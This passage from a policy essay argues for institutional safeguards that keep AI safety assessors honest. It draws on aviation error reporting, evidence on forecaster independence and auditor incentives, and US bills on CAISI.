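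On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood how low they could safely fly. All 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator does not use the reports to punish them, and it usually waives the penalty for accidentally breaking a rule if they report the mistake within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

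Evidence from Denmark strongly suggests that fear of punishment keeps people from reporting errors. In 2001, the country introduced legal protection for aviation staff who reported them. Its air traffic control service received more than 900 reports in the following year, compared with about 15 in the year before the change. The increase does not prove that the law made flying safer. Air travel has become much safer since the 1970s, but better aircraft and training explain a good part of that.

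The same protection might encourage an intelligence analyst to admit that an estimate depends on one unchecked assumption, or an AI tester to admit that a test was badly set up. AISI's accident in July 2026 followed a decision about internet access that had become unsafe as models improved, a problem that a routine error report could reveal early. However, pilots often learn of a mistake within seconds, while analysts may not learn of theirs for years. The draft Great American AI Act has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers, but whistleblowers usually report other people's misconduct, and people who want to report their own honest mistakes need a different kind of protection.

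### Independence in law and in practice

Fixed terms, a legal mandate and secure funding would give superiors fewer ways to punish an unwelcome finding, and publication by default would make it harder to suppress one. Economists have studied a similar arrangement for budget forecasts, which resemble threat assessments because leaders want a particular answer and the answer can later be checked against events. Jeffrey Frankel and Jesse Schreger found in 2013 that European governments' budget forecasts were too optimistic, but less so in euro countries where an independent body supplied the forecasts. Governments that create such bodies may already be more careful than others, so independence may not explain the whole difference.

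A fixed term gives an official only limited protection from dismissal. FBI directors have ten-year terms, but President Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made independent agencies harder to sustain. One of them, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. That decision may not settle the question for lower officials appointed by department heads, but a law that gave CAISI's director a secure term might well face a court challenge.

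Neither of the main bills on CAISI seems to rely on such a promise. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the centre a basis in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress provided for 2026, though Congress would still have to approve the money itself. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Transformer attributes this to a House rule that limits how much a bill can authorize.

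A permanent legal basis would make CAISI harder to abolish and might help it recruit, since staff would have less reason to fear the next administration closing it. It would not make anyone listen to CAISI, or stop the White House from asking CAISI staff to report to it informally, as PBS News described in November. The bill also does little for openness. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Security and Innovation Act*, developers would volunteer for confidential evaluations, and the law would protect the information they shared from public disclosure. This might persuade more developers to take part, but it is nearly the opposite of publication by default.

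Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released the broader Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in early June. It would let the commerce secretary appoint CAISI's director, and the appointment clause sets no fixed term. It would also instruct the centre to assess both American and foreign systems, which would make it harder to drop the American ones quietly. The draft proposed giving CAISI $100 million and moving it out of NIST, but it would also block many state AI laws, so most Democrats did not support it.

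The sponsors then divided it up. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Capitol Releases describes as an updated version of the parts that concern the Commerce Department, with a narrower limit on state laws. The largest developers would have to submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The under secretary would probably be a political appointee, with better access to the president than CAISI's director has and more reason to please him. PolicyRisk (2026) notes that the bill would exempt the assessment reports given to the under secretary from freedom-of-information requests.

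Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In early December there was still no sign that the House had voted on either of these two bills. If they do not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Who chooses the auditor

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a federal clearinghouse that would change private auditors' incentives. Developers now test their own models or choose the company that does, so an auditor who is too critical may lose the next contract. The clearinghouse would assign auditors to developers, accredit the auditors, and set minimum standards. Fees from developers who chose to join would pay for the system.

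An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing assessors' incentives could make their reports more accurate. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. Esther Duflo and three other economists helped the state regulator test a different system at a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other inspectors to repeat some of their measurements. Later it also paid the auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report illegal emissions as legal, and the factories reduced their pollution.

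This is some of the best evidence for any of the remedies, because it measured what assessors did when their incentives changed. But the system changed several incentives at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging whether an AI model is dangerous, though a second team could rerun many AI tests in the same way. A more serious problem for the clearinghouse is that its fees would be voluntary. A developer that found the auditors too strict could leave, so the clearinghouse might be lenient with the largest developers to protect its income. Compulsory fees would solve this but would need a stronger law.

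### The case against insulating assessors

Protecting analysts from leaders can also distance them from those leaders, as Betts warned. Tetlock and Mellers describe a trade-off between independence and responsiveness, because a leader may properly ask analysts to re-examine the evidence but not to slant it, and the two requests can sound alike. A rule keeping ministers away from analysts would prevent some pressure but also some useful questions. CAISI already has expertise but little influence. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy Department or the Pentagon, partly because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth can conflict with safety. The move might give CAISI more influence, but it would also expose it to another department's interests.

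Secrecy is sometimes justified, such as while a developer is still fixing a faulty safeguard. Publication by default would need exceptions, and officials who want to hide an embarrassing result will try to use them. An agency could limit this by publishing the conclusion at once and the technical details after a fixed delay, which it could extend only if someone outside the agency agreed. Secret forecasts can still be scored if the assessor records them beforehand and a congressional committee or an inspector with a security clearance can check the results.

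Independent bodies have interests of their own. An AI tester with a guaranteed budget still wants a larger one, which gives it a reason to find dangers, and it may defend an old estimate to protect its reputation. If no minister can dismiss its director, the public also has fewer ways to correct it if it does its job badly. Checking a random sample of its work would reduce this risk with little effect on its independence, as long as the government cannot choose the sample.
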